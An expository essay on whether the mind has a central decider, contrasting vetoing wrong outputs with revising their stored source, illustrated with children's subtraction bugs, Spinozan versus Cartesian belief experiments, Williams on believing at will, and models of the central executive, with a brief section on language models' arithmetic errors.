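# Whether the mind has a central decider, and how agents correct learned errors

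## The question and an example of a learned error

Theories of the mind differ over whether a single process controls a person's beliefs and actions. In some theories, perception, memory and habit supply candidate beliefs and actions, and one process, the *central decider*, makes the final decision on them. Descartes gave the will roughly this role. Many psychologists posit a similar process, the *central executive*, which directs attention, switches between tasks and inhibits responses, but it need not make the final decision about what a person believes. For instance, iCog's *What is the central executive?* describes the executive's operations as "accept-or-reject", but this means that computations on stored data either run or do not run, one at a time, which is different from judging whether a claim is true.

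In the other picture, the mind is a program that keeps rewriting itself. Many processes run at the same time, and each can change the rules, associations and memories that the others will later use. No central decider oversees them or inspects the result.

The two pictures explain wrong beliefs differently. Suppose a woman believes that the last train leaves at 11:40, when it leaves at 11:20. If her mind has a central decider, she holds the belief because the decider accepted it, and the decider can in principle reject it once she sees the timetable. If her mind is a self-rewriting program, she learned the belief in the same way as her true ones, and nothing marks it as false. It will keep affecting what she does, such as when she leaves a party or what she tells her friends, until some other process happens to change it.

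### Three questions in one

The dispute packs together three questions, and an answer to one of them does not fix the answers to the others:

1. Is there one decider, or are there many interacting processes?
2. Does rejection come before a belief has formed, or only afterwards?
3. When the mind rejects an output, does the stored source of the error change?

Whether the mind has one decider or many is a separate question from whether they act before or after a belief forms. A single decider could act afterward. Spinoza thought that understanding an idea already means believing it, which allows for a decider that only corrects existing beliefs. Many processes could also act before a belief forms, as when two memories conflict and neither becomes a belief.

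The stored source of an error is easier to overlook. An inspector at the end of a production line can throw out every bent spoon while the press that bends them goes unrepaired. Adding inspectors or moving them to the middle of the line doesn't fix the press, and a factory with no inspectors may still have a mechanic who repairs it. Likewise, proving that the mind has or lacks a central decider would not show whether it can correct what it has wrongly learned.

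An *output* here is whatever a process passes on, whether an answer, a movement, or a belief used in further reasoning. Its source is what the mind has stored and uses to produce it. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) shows the difference. Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites and doesn't think about it for several days. Then, while watching a video about molluscs with his daughter, he remembers it and tells her. The stored belief helped cause his remark, but it had existed for days without causing any.

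Suppose that what Kai read was false. Something might stop him just as he opens his mouth. This would be a *veto*, which stops an output that is already prepared without necessarily changing what produced it. Kai would stay silent but still be wrong about snails. *Revision* changes the stored belief, rule, memory or weight that produced the wrong output, so that Kai would no longer be disposed to make the remark. Some philosophers, called dispositionalists, identify belief with a pattern of actual and potential behaviour and treat inner storage as incidental. They can make the same distinction by asking whether Kai is still disposed to make the remark, as he would be after a veto but not after revision.

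### Fifty-two minus thirty-seven

Arithmetic is a clearer example than snails, because everyone agrees on the right answer and every step is visible on the page. To work out 52 − 37 in columns, a child who knows how to borrow sees that 7 is more than 2, takes a ten from the 5, and subtracts 7 from 12 to get 5. In the tens column, 4 − 3 = 1, so the answer is 15.

Another child subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column, whichever is on top. In the units she does 7 − 2 = 5, in the tens 5 − 3 = 2, and she writes 25. She is following a rule, not guessing or losing concentration. She will answer 57 to 81 − 38, where the right answer is 43, but she will correctly answer 27 to 58 − 31, because no bottom digit is larger than the one above it.

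Many real children make this error. In *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition*, VanLehn (1983) reported on 1,147 subtraction tests analysed by a diagnostic program called Debuggy. In 375 of them, the program could explain the wrong answers by one or more consistent faults in the method, which VanLehn called bugs. In 103 of those 375, the only bug diagnosed was this one, Smaller-From-Larger. The next most common diagnosis accounted for 34. More recently, *Interleaved Learning in Elementary School Mathematics* cites a finding that 30% of calculation errors in three-digit subtraction come from consistently taking the smaller number from the greater.

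The girl's method is a *learned error*, a wrong belief or procedure that an agent has learned and that repeatedly produces wrong outputs. A *slip* is a wrong output from an agent who has the right knowledge but fails to apply it this time. *Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) defines a slip as an action that the person did not intend. In one of its examples, a driver heading for the fish store knows where it is, but the route is almost the same as his route home. His attention wanders at the turning, and he ends up at home without any fish.

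A slip and a learned error can look identical on paper. An adult who subtracts competently might borrow a ten in 52 − 37, forget to reduce the 5 to a 4, and write 25. Distinguishing her from the girl requires looking at more than one sum. Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, counted a child's errors as systematic only if a procedure would produce all of that child's wrong answers on the test, digit for digit. A procedure that only identified the hard problems would not meet this demanding standard.

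However, children's behaviour does not always fit the definition. Debuggy attributed the errors in 239 of the 1,147 tests to slips alone, found no errors in 112, and could not diagnose 421, more than a third. VanLehn also found that bugs appear and disappear over short periods, sometimes in the middle of a test, and that one bug often replaces another. The idea that a learned error stays unchanged until someone corrects it is therefore an idealisation. It fits the girl in the example, who subtracts the smaller digit from the larger every time, but fits some real children better than others.

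People also discover slips and learned errors in different ways. They catch many slips in the act, and Norman inferred that there must be a mechanism, a *monitor*, that monitors behaviour and is separate from whatever selects and carries out the act. The monitor need not be able to stop the act, since Norman noted that people sometimes catch a slip just before it happens but too late to prevent it. But a monitor that compares what a person does with what she meant to do would not catch the girl's error, because she meant to take 2 from 7 and did. UXmatters' *Designing with the Mind in Mind* (2020) makes the general point that when an error follows from an intentional choice, people detect it only afterwards, from feedback.

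### What a veto needs, and what revision needs

The girl can get feedback without a teacher by adding her answer to the number she took away. 25 + 37 is 62, not the 52 she started with, so she knows 25 is wrong and crosses it out. Crossing it out is a veto, and it worked because the check did not use the faulty procedure.

Checks that use the faulty method are much less useful. If she does the subtraction again, she gets 25 again. If she subtracts her answer from 52 to see whether she gets 37, her method gives 52 − 25 = 33, and she rightly becomes suspicious. But suppose a friend has told her the correct answer, 15. Her method gives 52 − 15 = 43, which isn't 37 either, so she rejects the correct answer too.

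Using a different operation for the check does not guarantee independence either. Suppose she has never learned to carry in addition or to borrow in subtraction. To check her answer of 25, she adds 37. She adds 5 and 7, writes down the 2, forgets the ten, then adds 2 and 3 and gets 52, the number she started with. The two learned errors have cancelled, and she is now more confident in her wrong answer than she was before. A veto therefore needs a check whose own errors do not mask the ones it is meant to catch, which is a stronger requirement than having a second method.

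If the check is sound and she crosses out the 25, her method still hasn't changed, so on the next page she answers 81 − 38 with 57. She may even learn to patch her answers. She found by adding back that 25 was ten too many, so she subtracts ten and writes 15, which is correct. But if she then subtracts ten from 57, she gets 47, when the correct answer is 43.

The patch fails because of where the error comes from. Take any two-digit subtraction that needs a borrow, and let *a* be the top digit in the units column and *b* the larger digit beneath it. The girl writes *b* − *a* in the units where she should write 10 + *a* − *b*, and her tens digit is one too high. Her answer is therefore too large by

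10 + (*b* − *a*) − (10 + *a* − *b*) = 2(*b* − *a*).

The error is 2 × 5 = 10 for 52 − 37 and 2 × 7 = 14 for 81 − 38, so no fixed correction to the output will work. Someone has to find the faulty step earlier in the procedure and change it.

The wrong answer alone does not identify that step. Children with another bug in VanLehn's glossary, Borrow-No-Decrement, add the ten to the units column but never take it from the tens. They compute 12 − 7 = 5 and 5 − 3 = 2, so they also write 25. Their answer to any such problem is exactly ten too large, so the two bugs give the same answer only when *b* − *a* is 5. A teacher who saw only the 25 would have good reason to guess Smaller-From-Larger, which was the whole diagnosis 103 times, against 10 for Borrow-No-Decrement, but she could be wrong. She can find out by setting 81 − 38, which a child with Smaller-From-Larger will answer with 57 and a child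 with Borrow-No-Decrement with 53. This is a small instance of *credit assignment*, the problem of working out which earlier step or stored item deserves the praise or blame for a result. The check by addition did not solve it, because that check shows only whether the answer is right and how far off it is, and several different faults can produce the same error.

A correct answer can hide a fault as well. The glossary also includes a bug in which the child reduces the tens digit properly but then takes the smaller unit from the larger as if no borrowing had taken place. On 52 − 37 this gives 4 − 3 = 1 and 7 − 2 = 5, which makes 15. No check on that output, however independent, would find anything wrong. (None of the tests in VanLehn's sample showed this bug, so it is a warning about what checks can miss and not a common predicament.)

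A teacher who has identified the girl's bug can still correct the wrong thing. On Brown and VanLehn's analysis, the girl swaps the top and bottom digits because she is missing the rule that tells her to borrow when the top digit is too small, and swapping gets her past the point where she is stuck. They derive other known bugs from the same gap, such as leaving the column blank, writing a zero, or giving up on the problem. If the teacher only forbids swapping, the girl may do one of these instead, so revision in this case means adding the missing rule.

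### Agents that learn without being children

The same distinctions apply to artificial agents that learn. A language model, a program trained to continue text, stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Its operator can add a filter that blocks a wrong answer before it reaches the user. But the filter doesn't change the weights, so if the fault lies there, the model will produce the same sort of answer the next time someone asks.

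Language models also make arithmetical errors, some of which look like slips and others like learned errors. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested leading models on adding long numbers and found that all of them did badly as the numbers grew. Two kinds of error accounted for 87.9% of the mistakes made by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of those by GPT-5 and 92.4% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro, all models from 2025. The first kind occurs at borderline carries, where two digits add up to 9 and the model carries anyway, or add up to 10 and it fails to carry. These errors largely fit the assumption that each borderline carry goes wrong independently with some probability *p*, so that a sum with *n* of them comes out right with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* were 5%, a sum with ten borderline carries would come out right about 60% of the time. Slips would produce this pattern, but it does not prove that the model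 has the right rule and occasionally fails to apply it. In the second kind of error, the model misaligns the two numbers. These errors often recur at regular intervals as the numbers get longer, perhaps because of how the model splits digits into chunks, and this regularity suggests that their cause is built into the system.

Some subtraction errors are hard to classify as either slips or learned errors. *Can LLMs subtract numbers?* (2025) tested eight models and found that their errors clustered where the second number is the larger. Asked for 37 − 52, such a model will often answer 15, without the minus sign. Probes of the models' internal states showed that they did encode whether the result should be negative. The errors resemble slips because the models had the right information but often didn't use it in the answer, and they resemble learned errors because they occurred on a definite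 class of problems. The models have probably learned to determine the sign correctly but have also learned a faulty way of producing the written answer from it.

The remedies that the study tried differ in what they change, as veto and revision do. Putting worked examples in the prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged, brought modest gains. Models that had gone through instruction tuning, a further round of training that changes the weights, gave the minus sign almost every time. But this result doesn't show whether the extra training repaired the step that used to drop the sign or added something that compensates for it.

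## Is an idea believed before it is judged?

Suppose a stranger at a party told the woman who was wrong about her train that the last one left at 11:40, and she believed it and planned her evening around it. On the *Cartesian account*, she understood the sentence, then judged it, and believed it only because she accepted it. On the *Spinozan account*, she believed the sentence as soon as she understood it, and could have rejected it only afterwards, with some effort.

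### Two procedures

Mandelbaum (2014), in *Thinking is Believing*, defends the Spinozan account and lays out both as sequences of steps. The Cartesian sequence is:

1. She understands the sentence without taking it to be true or false.
2. She assesses it, though she may also suspend judgement.
3. She accepts it or rejects it. Both are things she actively does, and both use the same mental processes.

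The Spinozan sequence is:

1. She understands the sentence and thereby believes it. This takes no effort, and she can't prevent it.
2. If she has time and attention to spare, she assesses it.
3. She endorses it, which leaves the belief in place, or she rejects it, which takes effort and uses a different system from the one that accepted it.

Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, compare the two accounts to two ways of running a library. One librarian puts a red tag on fiction and a blue tag on nonfiction, so she knows she hasn't read an untagged book yet. Another tags only the fiction, which is less work, but she mistakes every unread novel for nonfiction. Once they have read all their books, they give the same answers. To find out which system a librarian uses, someone has to put a new novel on the shelf, stop her from reading it, and ask her what it is.

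In the Cartesian sequence, a central decider could judge each idea after the woman understood it, and she would believe only the ideas it accepted, whereas in the Spinozan sequence it could only review beliefs she already had and reject some of them. But neither sequence needs a central decider. Acceptance in the Cartesian sequence might result from several memories competing, with no single process choosing between them. Rejection in the Spinozan sequence might also involve several mechanisms, a possibility that Porot and Mandelbaum leave open in *Belief: Dumb, Cold, & Cynical*.

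### What Descartes and Spinoza wrote

The philosophers' own views were more complicated than the theories psychologists named after them. In his *Principles of Philosophy* (1644), Descartes counted the power to give or withhold assent at will among our most evident notions. In the Fourth Meditation, he assigned understanding to the intellect, which supplies ideas, and judgement to the will, which affirms or denies them. This is close to the Cartesian account. However, Mandelbaum reports that the historian Alan Nelson reads Descartes as saying that a person who wants to withhold assent from the claim that Santa Claus exists has to think of something that would make it false, such as an empty North Pole. The new thought then overwhelms the old one. If Nelson is right, Descartes also thought that people believe whatever they think, and that they can only overwhelm one belief with another.

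Spinoza denied that the will is anything separate from ideas. Steinberg (2022), in *Spinoza’s Dynamic Theory of Mind in the 21st Century*, discusses Spinoza's example of a mind that perceives a winged horse and nothing else. Such a mind would regard the horse as present and would have no reason to doubt it. It could doubt or deny the horse's existence only if it also had an idea that excluded the horse, or realised that its idea of the horse was inadequate. On Steinberg's reading, the excluding idea must also be stronger than the one it excludes. For example, the sun still looks close to someone who knows how far away it is, but her knowledge is stronger than the appearance and keeps her from misjudging the distance.

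The modern Spinozan account keeps Spinoza's claim that belief comes first but adds a separate, effortful system for rejection. A central decider could be part of that system, whereas Spinoza's theory has no place for one, because ideas prevail over one another by their own strength. Peters (2017) notes in *On the Automaticity and Ethics of Belief* that modern Spinozans also distinguish unconscious acceptance from conscious endorsement, which Spinoza did not.

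### Interrupting the librarian

Gilbert and colleagues tested the two accounts by interrupting people just after they had learned whether a claim was true. The researchers told 35 students they would learn Hopi words. A computer showed each student 28 definitions, such as "A twyrin is a doctor", for eight seconds each. The words were made up, so the students could not use what they already knew to judge the definitions. After most definitions, the word *true* or *false* appeared for three seconds. On some trials, a tone sounded three quarters of a second after this word appeared, and the students had to press a button as fast as they could. Later the computer asked questions such as "Is a twyrin a doctor?", and the students chose *true*, *false*, *no information* or *never seen*.

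| Definition and answer | Not interrupted | Interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| True, identified as true | 55% | 58% |
| False, identified as false | 55% | 35% |
| True, misidentified as false | 22% | 17% |
| False, misidentified as true | 21% | 33% |

Interruptions harmed the students' memory of which definitions were false but not of which were true, a statistically significant difference that the Spinozan account predicts. The account specifically predicts that interrupted students will mistake false definitions for true ones. That mistake rose from 21% to 33%, but the rise narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.067). Each student saw only two interrupted false definitions, so the result rests on at most 70 answers. Correct answers about false definitions fell by 20 percentage points while wrong answers of *true* rose by only 12, so some students lost track of a false definition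 without coming to think it true.

Perhaps the students chose to assume that what they read was true, as people often reasonably do. In that case they should have been able to drop the assumption when they knew in advance that a claim was false. To test this, Gilbert and colleagues showed 20 women videos of smiling men, with the word *true* or *false* before or after each face to indicate whether the man was really happy. Interruptions reduced correct identification of false smiles from 65% to 35%, but not of true smiles (60% without interruption, 65% with it). Seeing the word first made no significant difference. However, each woman saw only one interrupted face of each kind in each order, so the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit from seeing the word first.

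In a third experiment, which used no tones, thirty students learned facts about an imaginary animal called a glark, such as that it has white fur. They then saw new statements about glarks and either judged whether they were true or simply read them as fast as possible. Students correctly judged 83.1% of false statements they had not seen before, but only 75.5% of those they had speed-read about ten seconds earlier. Speed-reading had the opposite effect on true statements, raising accuracy from 91.6% to 95.9%. Students who had judged a false statement the first time were more accurate the second time, so the drop in accuracy after speed-reading was not caused by seeing the statement twice.

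These experiments measured what people remembered or judged to be true, which may differ from what they would act on. Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993), in *You can't not believe everything you read*, therefore asked people to sentence criminals. Participants read two crime reports that printed true statements in black and false ones in red. The false statements made one crime look worse and the other look milder. While reading, some participants also had to search for the digit 5 among numbers crawling across the screen.

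In *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?*, participants with no digits to search for recommended an average sentence of 7.03 years when the false details made the crime worse and 6.03 years when they excused it. Distracted participants used the false details more, even though red print marked them as details to ignore. They recommended an average of 5.83 years when the false details excused the crime and nearly twice as long when they made it worse. Distraction also led participants to rate the criminals as more dangerous and less likeable when the false details were incriminating.

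### From misremembering to belief

To get from these results to the claim that people automatically believe whatever they understand, Spinozans need several premises:

1. People understand a claim before they assess it, and the distraction interrupts only the assessment.
2. If something interrupts a series of mental processes, what remains is the output of the earlier ones.
3. Distracted people take claims marked false to be true, but do not take claims marked true to be false.
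4. So the output of understanding a claim is acceptance, and not a neutral grasp of what it says.
5. Distraction reveals this acceptance and does not cause it, so people also accept claims when nothing distracts them.
6. People use the accepted claims in reasoning, for instance when they choose a prison sentence, and this is what beliefs do.

Peters challenges the fifth premise. A single process might both understand and assess a claim, staying neutral while it has enough resources and switching to acceptance only when the load becomes too heavy. The Hopi results would then be the same, but a person with no other task would not believe everything she read. The glark experiment had no tones, but it doesn't rule this out, because students were urged to read fast and Peters argues that time pressure is also a load.

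Mandelbaum extends the conclusion to every thought that could be true or false, whether it comes from a speaker, perception or imagination. He holds that belief comes in degrees, and that thinking of a claim raises a person's confidence in it at least enough that it would normally affect behaviour, given a suitable desire, though not necessarily to certainty. If he is right, a woman who wonders whether her train leaves at 11:20, 11:40 or midnight believes all three in turn, and may go on believing more than one.

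This sounds absurd if all her beliefs belong to one consistent set. But Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2018) argue in *Against dispositionalism* that people store beliefs in separate fragments, which can contradict one another because different situations activate different fragments. They cite the philosopher David Lewis, who once believed that Nassau Street ran north to south, that it was parallel to a railway, and that the railway ran east to west. He could hold all three beliefs because he didn't bring them together. So the Spinozan account does not require a person to notice, assert or reconcile everything she believes.

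### Memory or guessing?

The third premise depends on how to interpret wrong answers. A student who has forgotten whether a definition was true or false has to guess, and a preference for guessing *true* can make her memory look lopsided when it isn't. Suppose that students remember the feedback with probability *m*, and otherwise guess *true* with probability *g*. Ignoring the other two buttons, they will be right about true definitions with probability

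*m* + (1 − *m*)*g*

and about false ones with probability

*m* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *g*).

If *g* is 0.8 and an interruption lowers *m* from 0.6 to 0.4 for both true and false definitions, accuracy falls from 92% to 88% on the true ones but from 68% to 52% on the false ones. The results appear to support the Spinozan view, even though memory worsened equally for both.

This simple explanation does not fit the Hopi experiment. A constant preference for guessing *true* would also have shown up without interruptions, but there the students correctly identified 55% of both the true and the false definitions. The preference would have had to appear or grow after an interruption. Gilbert and colleagues also checked for guessing in two ways. They included definitions that the students had never seen, and students called 8% of these false and only 3% true. They also measured response times, assuming that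 people take longer to answer when they are guessing. Students were no slower to misidentify a false definition as true after an interruption than without one.

The checks are useful but leave a gap, because a student who has never seen a definition is in a different position from one who remembers the definition but has forgotten the feedback. The *no information* button was for definitions that had come without feedback, so a student who knew there had been feedback but couldn't remember it had no accurate answer to give. Street and Kingstone (2016) tested what happens when people can say they are unsure. As Peters describes the experiment, participants watched clips of people lying or telling the truth and learned which it was, on some trials while also having to respond to a tone. Those who later had to choose between *truth* and *lie* tended to choose *truth*, but those who could also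 answer *unsure* did not. This result favoured the Cartesian account, as did an earlier study by Street and Richardson (2015) that allowed for guessing.

Nadarevic and Erdfelder tested memory for the tags more directly. If people tag only false claims, they should not remember especially well that a claim was true. In their 2013 experiment, also described by Peters, participants read statements from three fictitious people. Hans always told the truth, Paul never did, and Fritz did half the time. Participants who knew this in advance remembered the sources of Hans's and Paul's statements equally well, and much better than the sources of Fritz's. This suggests that they tagged both truths and falsehoods, like the librarian with red and blue tags, and left the uncertain statements untagged. A Spinozan can reply that participants had time to consciously endorse Hans's statements. But Peters points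 out that participants should then have stored Fritz's statements as true too, which leaves their poor memory for the sources of those statements unexplained.

The same psychologists, Nadarevic and Erdfelder, later added a distraction in *More evidence against the Spinozan model* (2019). It weakened memory for *true* feedback, whereas the Spinozan account predicts that distraction should harm memory only for *false* feedback, because there are no *true* tags to disrupt. The Psychonomic Society's commentary on the paper, *How do we decide what's true or false?*, suggests that people tag whatever is worth knowing. A student who learns that a twyrin is not a doctor still knows almost nothing about what a twyrin is, and so may not bother to remember it. In a trivia quiz, however, it is useful to know both which answers are right and which are wrong. If so, the Hopi result may reflect how people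 learn vocabulary more than how they form beliefs in general.

### Claims that people have reason to doubt

Outside the laboratory, people usually know something about the subject of a claim. Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2009) replaced the nonsense definitions with statements such as "Soft soap is edible". According to Peters, distraction did not lead participants to accept false statements when they had strong relevant beliefs. Participants might still have accepted the statements at first and then consulted their older beliefs during the test, so the researchers shortened the time allowed for answering. This reduced performance considerably on new statements but only moderately on statements participants had already seen while distracted, which suggests that they had done some of the checking then.

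In a further experiment, Richter and colleagues flashed three-word sentences one word at a time and asked participants only whether the last word was spelled correctly. Participants were faster and more accurate at confirming a correct spelling when the sentence was true, and at reporting a misspelling when it was false. They had apparently assessed whether the sentence was true, although nobody had asked them to and they had very little time. Spinozans may answer that rejecting a sentence takes little effort when a person already knows it is false. But this weakens their claim that acceptance is automatic while rejection is slow and optional, since people in this experiment seem to have rejected false sentences automatically too.

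Plausibility may matter even when people have no firm knowledge of the answer. In *Plausibility matters*, Vorms, Harris and colleagues (2022) report a preregistered repeat of the Hopi experiment with plausible and implausible claims. The bias towards truth did not appear for implausible claims, which participants instead seemed to encode as false. Vorms and colleagues also report ruling out explanations compatible with Gilbert's account. Ford and Nadarevic (2025), who ran a preregistered follow-up, describe the reversal more cautiously. They note that participants in the 2022 study were significantly better at identifying truths than falsehoods when statements were plausible, but that the opposite pattern for implausible statements was only a trend. The 2022 study is therefore better evidence that the bias towards truth depends on plausibility than that people automatically disbelieve implausible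 claims.

People also seem able to remain neutral, which the Spinozan account rules out. In another experiment described by Peters, Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) showed participants a face with a statement such as "This person thinks that things turn out for the best." They marked some statements as true, some as false, and left others unmarked. Participants then had to decide quickly whether a string of letters was an English word. If they automatically took every statement to be true, they should have recognised "optimist" equally fast after a statement marked true and an unmarked one. They were faster after the statement marked true. Since Mandelbaum allows for degrees of belief, he could reply that the marking strengthened an existing belief. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against the idea that an untagged claim looks exactly like a confirmed one than against all automatic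 belief.

### What the Spinozans can still say

Spinozans give little weight to most people's confidence that they can consider a claim without believing it. *Spinozan Doxasticism About Delusions* (Bongiorno, 2021) sets out Mandelbaum's reply that people can sometimes introspect the content of a belief but never its functional role, meaning what it causes them to infer and do. Someone may be aware of thinking that clouds are cotton candy but be unable to tell by introspection whether the thought is functioning as a belief. She often has to work out what she believes from her past behaviour, as she might if asked whether she was prone to altitude sickness.

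This reply protects the account from objections based on introspection, but it makes evidence from behaviour more important, because almost any failure to observe a belief can be explained away if the belief can be unconscious, weak, and at odds with another belief in a separate fragment. The crime reports provide such evidence, since the false details changed what people recommended. Porot and Mandelbaum emphasise this, and add that repetition makes people rate even "The Earth is a perfect square" as somewhat more true. But a higher rating need not amount to belief, and the false details had a large effect only on people who were distracted.

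The evidence suggests that people who are busy or rushed often treat a plausible claim as true even when someone has told them it is false. It doesn't support the claim that nobody can think of an idea without believing it, because knowledge, plausibility and the chance to say "unsure" all affect the results. The woman at the party may well have believed the stranger before she judged what he said, particularly if she was talking to someone else at the time. If he had told her that the last train left at 25 o'clock, there would be much less reason to think she believed him, even for a moment.

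### Can a thinker decide to believe?

Even if people can pause before believing a claim, it doesn't follow that they can believe whatever they like. Suppose someone offers the woman £1,000 to believe that her train leaves at midnight. She can say that it does, or act as if it did, but she can't simply decide to believe it. Bernard Williams, in *Deciding to Believe* (1973), argued that this inability follows from what a belief is, whereas the inability to blush at will is just a limitation of human psychology.

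Williams starts from the premise that to believe something is to take it to be true. If a woman could believe things at will, she could acquire a belief whether or not it was true, and she would know this about herself. Suppose she uses this power to believe that the train leaves at midnight. If she knows she has the belief only because she chose it, she has no reason to regard it as a guide to when the train leaves, so she can't regard it as one of her beliefs. She would have to be unaware of how she acquired it. But the same would be true of every belief she acquired this way, and Williams doubted that anyone could know she had such a power if she could never recognise a case of using it.

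Jonathan Bennett found a gap in this last step. In *Why Is Belief Involuntary?* (1990), he imagined a community whose members can acquire beliefs at will but always forget doing so. They could still know in general that they have this power, for instance by observing one another. Bennett's case suggests that Williams did not prove that believing at will is impossible. It does not undermine the narrower point that the woman cannot, with full awareness, hold a belief while seeing it as one she chose regardless of its truth.

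In *Controlling Attitudes* (2006), Pamela Hieronymi explained the difficulty in terms of the question that a belief answers. To believe that the train leaves at midnight is to have settled whether it does. A timetable bears on that question, but the £1,000 bears only on whether it would be good to have the belief. The woman can decide that it would be, but this gives her only a reason to bring the belief about, and she still has no view on when the train leaves.

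She can act on that reason by managing her own attitudes, much as she might manage someone else's. She could go to a hypnotist, or spend her time with people who keep telling her about the midnight train. If she had the influence, she could get the railway to run a train at midnight, read the new timetable, come to believe it, and collect her money. Hieronymi contrasted this kind of control with the control people have over their beliefs simply by considering what is true. When the woman concludes from the timetable that the train leaves at 11:20, she needs no further act to believe it.

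Levy and Mandelbaum (2014) give managing a larger role, because they think merely encountering claims produces beliefs. They argue that people who know this should be careful about what they expose themselves to, for instance when they choose a television channel. Peters replies that knowing about the tendency might weaken it. He draws an analogy with an experiment by Moskowitz and Li (2011), in which some participants wrote about a time when they had failed to treat Black men as equals. In a later task that measured automatic stereotypes, these participants suppressed the stereotypes, and none reported having tried to. Peters acknowledges that nobody has shown that automatic belief works the same way. But if it does, a goal could keep out some beliefs without the person consciously rejecting each one.

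### What this implies for a central decider

Williams's argument limits even a Cartesian decider. It might make the final decision about what a person believes, but it could not consciously choose her beliefs the way she chooses a dessert, because it would have to judge what is true. Hieronymi's account makes it less clear that the will has anything left to do once a person has settled that question. This counts against Descartes's view that the will affirms ideas supplied by the intellect, but not against the possibility that a single process in the mind settles all such questions.

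A Spinozan result would count against a decider that has to approve every belief before a person can hold it, but some other kind of decider could still exist. In some countries the highest court reviews a law only after it has come into force, and can then strike it down. A mind could work the same way, with a single process reviewing beliefs that already affect what the person does. The results could equally come from many separate processes, each rejecting claims that conflict with what it has stored. The distraction experiments measure when rejection happens and how much effort it takes, and both arrangements could produce the same timings.

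Such a result also would not show what happens to the stored error when a person rejects it. In the library comparison, the librarian puts a *fiction* tag on the book, and anyone who later takes it down sees the tag. This is revision, because it changes the stored item. But if people store beliefs in fragments, a woman who reads the timetable may add the belief that the train leaves at 11:20 and keep the old belief elsewhere. She would then give the right time when asked about trains, but still act on the old belief by ordering another drink at 11:15.

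## Does the mind have a central executive?

To catch the 11:20 train, the woman at the party has to keep the time in mind while someone talks to her, break off the conversation, and turn down a drink she would normally accept. Many psychologists attribute tasks like these to the central executive. She can do all of them without judging whether the train really leaves at 11:20.

The idea grew out of research on short-term memory. Atkinson and Shiffrin had described short-term memory in 1971 as a controlling executive that coordinates learning and recall, but Baddeley and Hitch (1974), in *Working Memory*, pointed out that there was very little evidence for this. They then divided the system into parts. In Baddeley's 1986 version, the phonological loop holds speech sounds, such as a phone number that someone repeats to herself, and the visuospatial sketchpad holds images and positions. The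 central executive controls what happens to the contents of both. In Baddeley's *Is Working Memory Still Working?*, the executive became an attentional system with limited capacity, assisted by another store, the episodic buffer. Baddeley (2021), in *Developing the Concept of Working Memory*, still describes it as an overall system for controlling attention.

### Competing habits

Norman and Shallice (1980), in *Attention to Action*, explained how such a system might control behaviour, and Baddeley later proposed their scheme as a possible account of his executive. The scheme has two levels. At the lower level, *schemas*, which are stored routines for practised actions such as changing gear, compete for control in a process called contention scheduling. At the upper level, a *supervisory attentional system* can favour one schema over another but doesn't carry out the action itself.

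A schema is dormant while it is unused in long-term memory, activated when something makes it ready, and selected when its activation passes a threshold. Once selected, it controls what the person does. Its activation depends on the larger routine it belongs to, how well the situation matches the conditions that trigger it, the person's motivation and deliberate attention, and the other active schemas.

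When the driver sets out for the fish store, his plan activates the schemas for each stage of the trip. As he approaches the turning, the road matches the trigger conditions of two of them, the turn for home and the turn for the store. To use invented numbers, a schema might need 5 units of activation to be selected. The homeward turn gets 6 from the familiar road, because he has made it hundreds of times. The turn for the store gets 2 from the road and 2 from his plan. If his mind wanders, the homeward turn wins by 6 to 4 and he ends up at home. If he is thinking about fish, attention might add 3 to the turn for the store, which then wins by 7 to 6.

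Norman and Shallice thought that people need this extra attention when an action is new, poorly learned, dangerous or critical, and when they have to plan or want to hold back a habit. Otherwise the competition alone is enough. In *Contention Scheduling and the Control of Routine Activities*, Cooper and Shallice later built a computer model of the lower level, in which routine actions compete within a hierarchy.

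The supervisory system therefore only biases the choice between schemas, and a strong enough habit can still override that bias. The bias also doesn't help when the favoured schema is faulty. The girl who subtracts the smaller digit from the larger may concentrate hard enough to ignore the classroom noise, but her only schema for the units column is the faulty one.

### Nine tests of three abilities

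Baddeley's early account put few limits on what the central executive could do, and researchers wanted to know whether it was one ability or several. In *The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions*, Miyake, Friedman and colleagues (2000) gave 137 undergraduates nine short tests, three for each of three abilities.

| Ability | What the students had to do |
|---|---|
| Switching | Alternate between adding 3 and subtracting 3 down a list of numbers |
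| Switching | Alternate between classifying digits as odd or even and letters as vowels or consonants |
| Switching | Alternate between reporting on a large shape and on the small shapes that compose it |
| Updating | Remember the latest word from each of several categories |
| Updating | Respond to the fourth tone of each pitch |
| Updating | Recall the last four letters of a list as it grows |
| Inhibition | Resist an automatic eye movement |
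| Inhibition | Withhold a practised response when a signal appears |
| Inhibition | Name the ink colour of a word that spells another colour (the Stroop task) |

Switching between tasks takes time. Students took an average of 15.5 seconds longer to work through a list of thirty numbers when they alternated between adding and subtracting than when they only added or only subtracted.

A student's score on any one test is hard to interpret, because someone might do badly on the Stroop task simply because she is slow to name colours. Miyake and Friedman (2012), in *The Nature and Organization of Individual Differences in Executive Functions*, call this the task-impurity problem. The remedy is to use several tests that look different but require the same ability, and to estimate what they have in common. In the simplest version, suppose that two tests of the same ability reflect it with strengths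 *a* and *b*, called loadings, and otherwise have nothing in common. Scores on the two tests will then have a correlation of

*a* × *b*.

If the tests measure two different abilities whose own correlation is *r*, the correlation between the scores will be

*a* × *b* × *r*.

Tests of closely related abilities can have weakly correlated scores. If each test has a loading of 0.5 on its ability and the abilities correlate at 0.6, the scores correlate at only 0.15. None of the correlations between the nine tests was above 0.34, and earlier researchers had often taken such low correlations as evidence that the executive was many unrelated things.

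Miyake and colleagues estimated correlations of 0.42 between switching and inhibition, 0.56 between switching and updating, and 0.63 between updating and inhibition. Differences between students in one ability would thus statistically account for between 18% and 40% of the differences in another. The researchers also compared models by how badly each fitted the scores. The model with three related abilities had a misfit of 20.29, compared with 36.17 for a model that treated the three as a single ability and 47.03 for one that treated them as completely unrelated. Chance was unlikely to explain why either alternative fitted worse.

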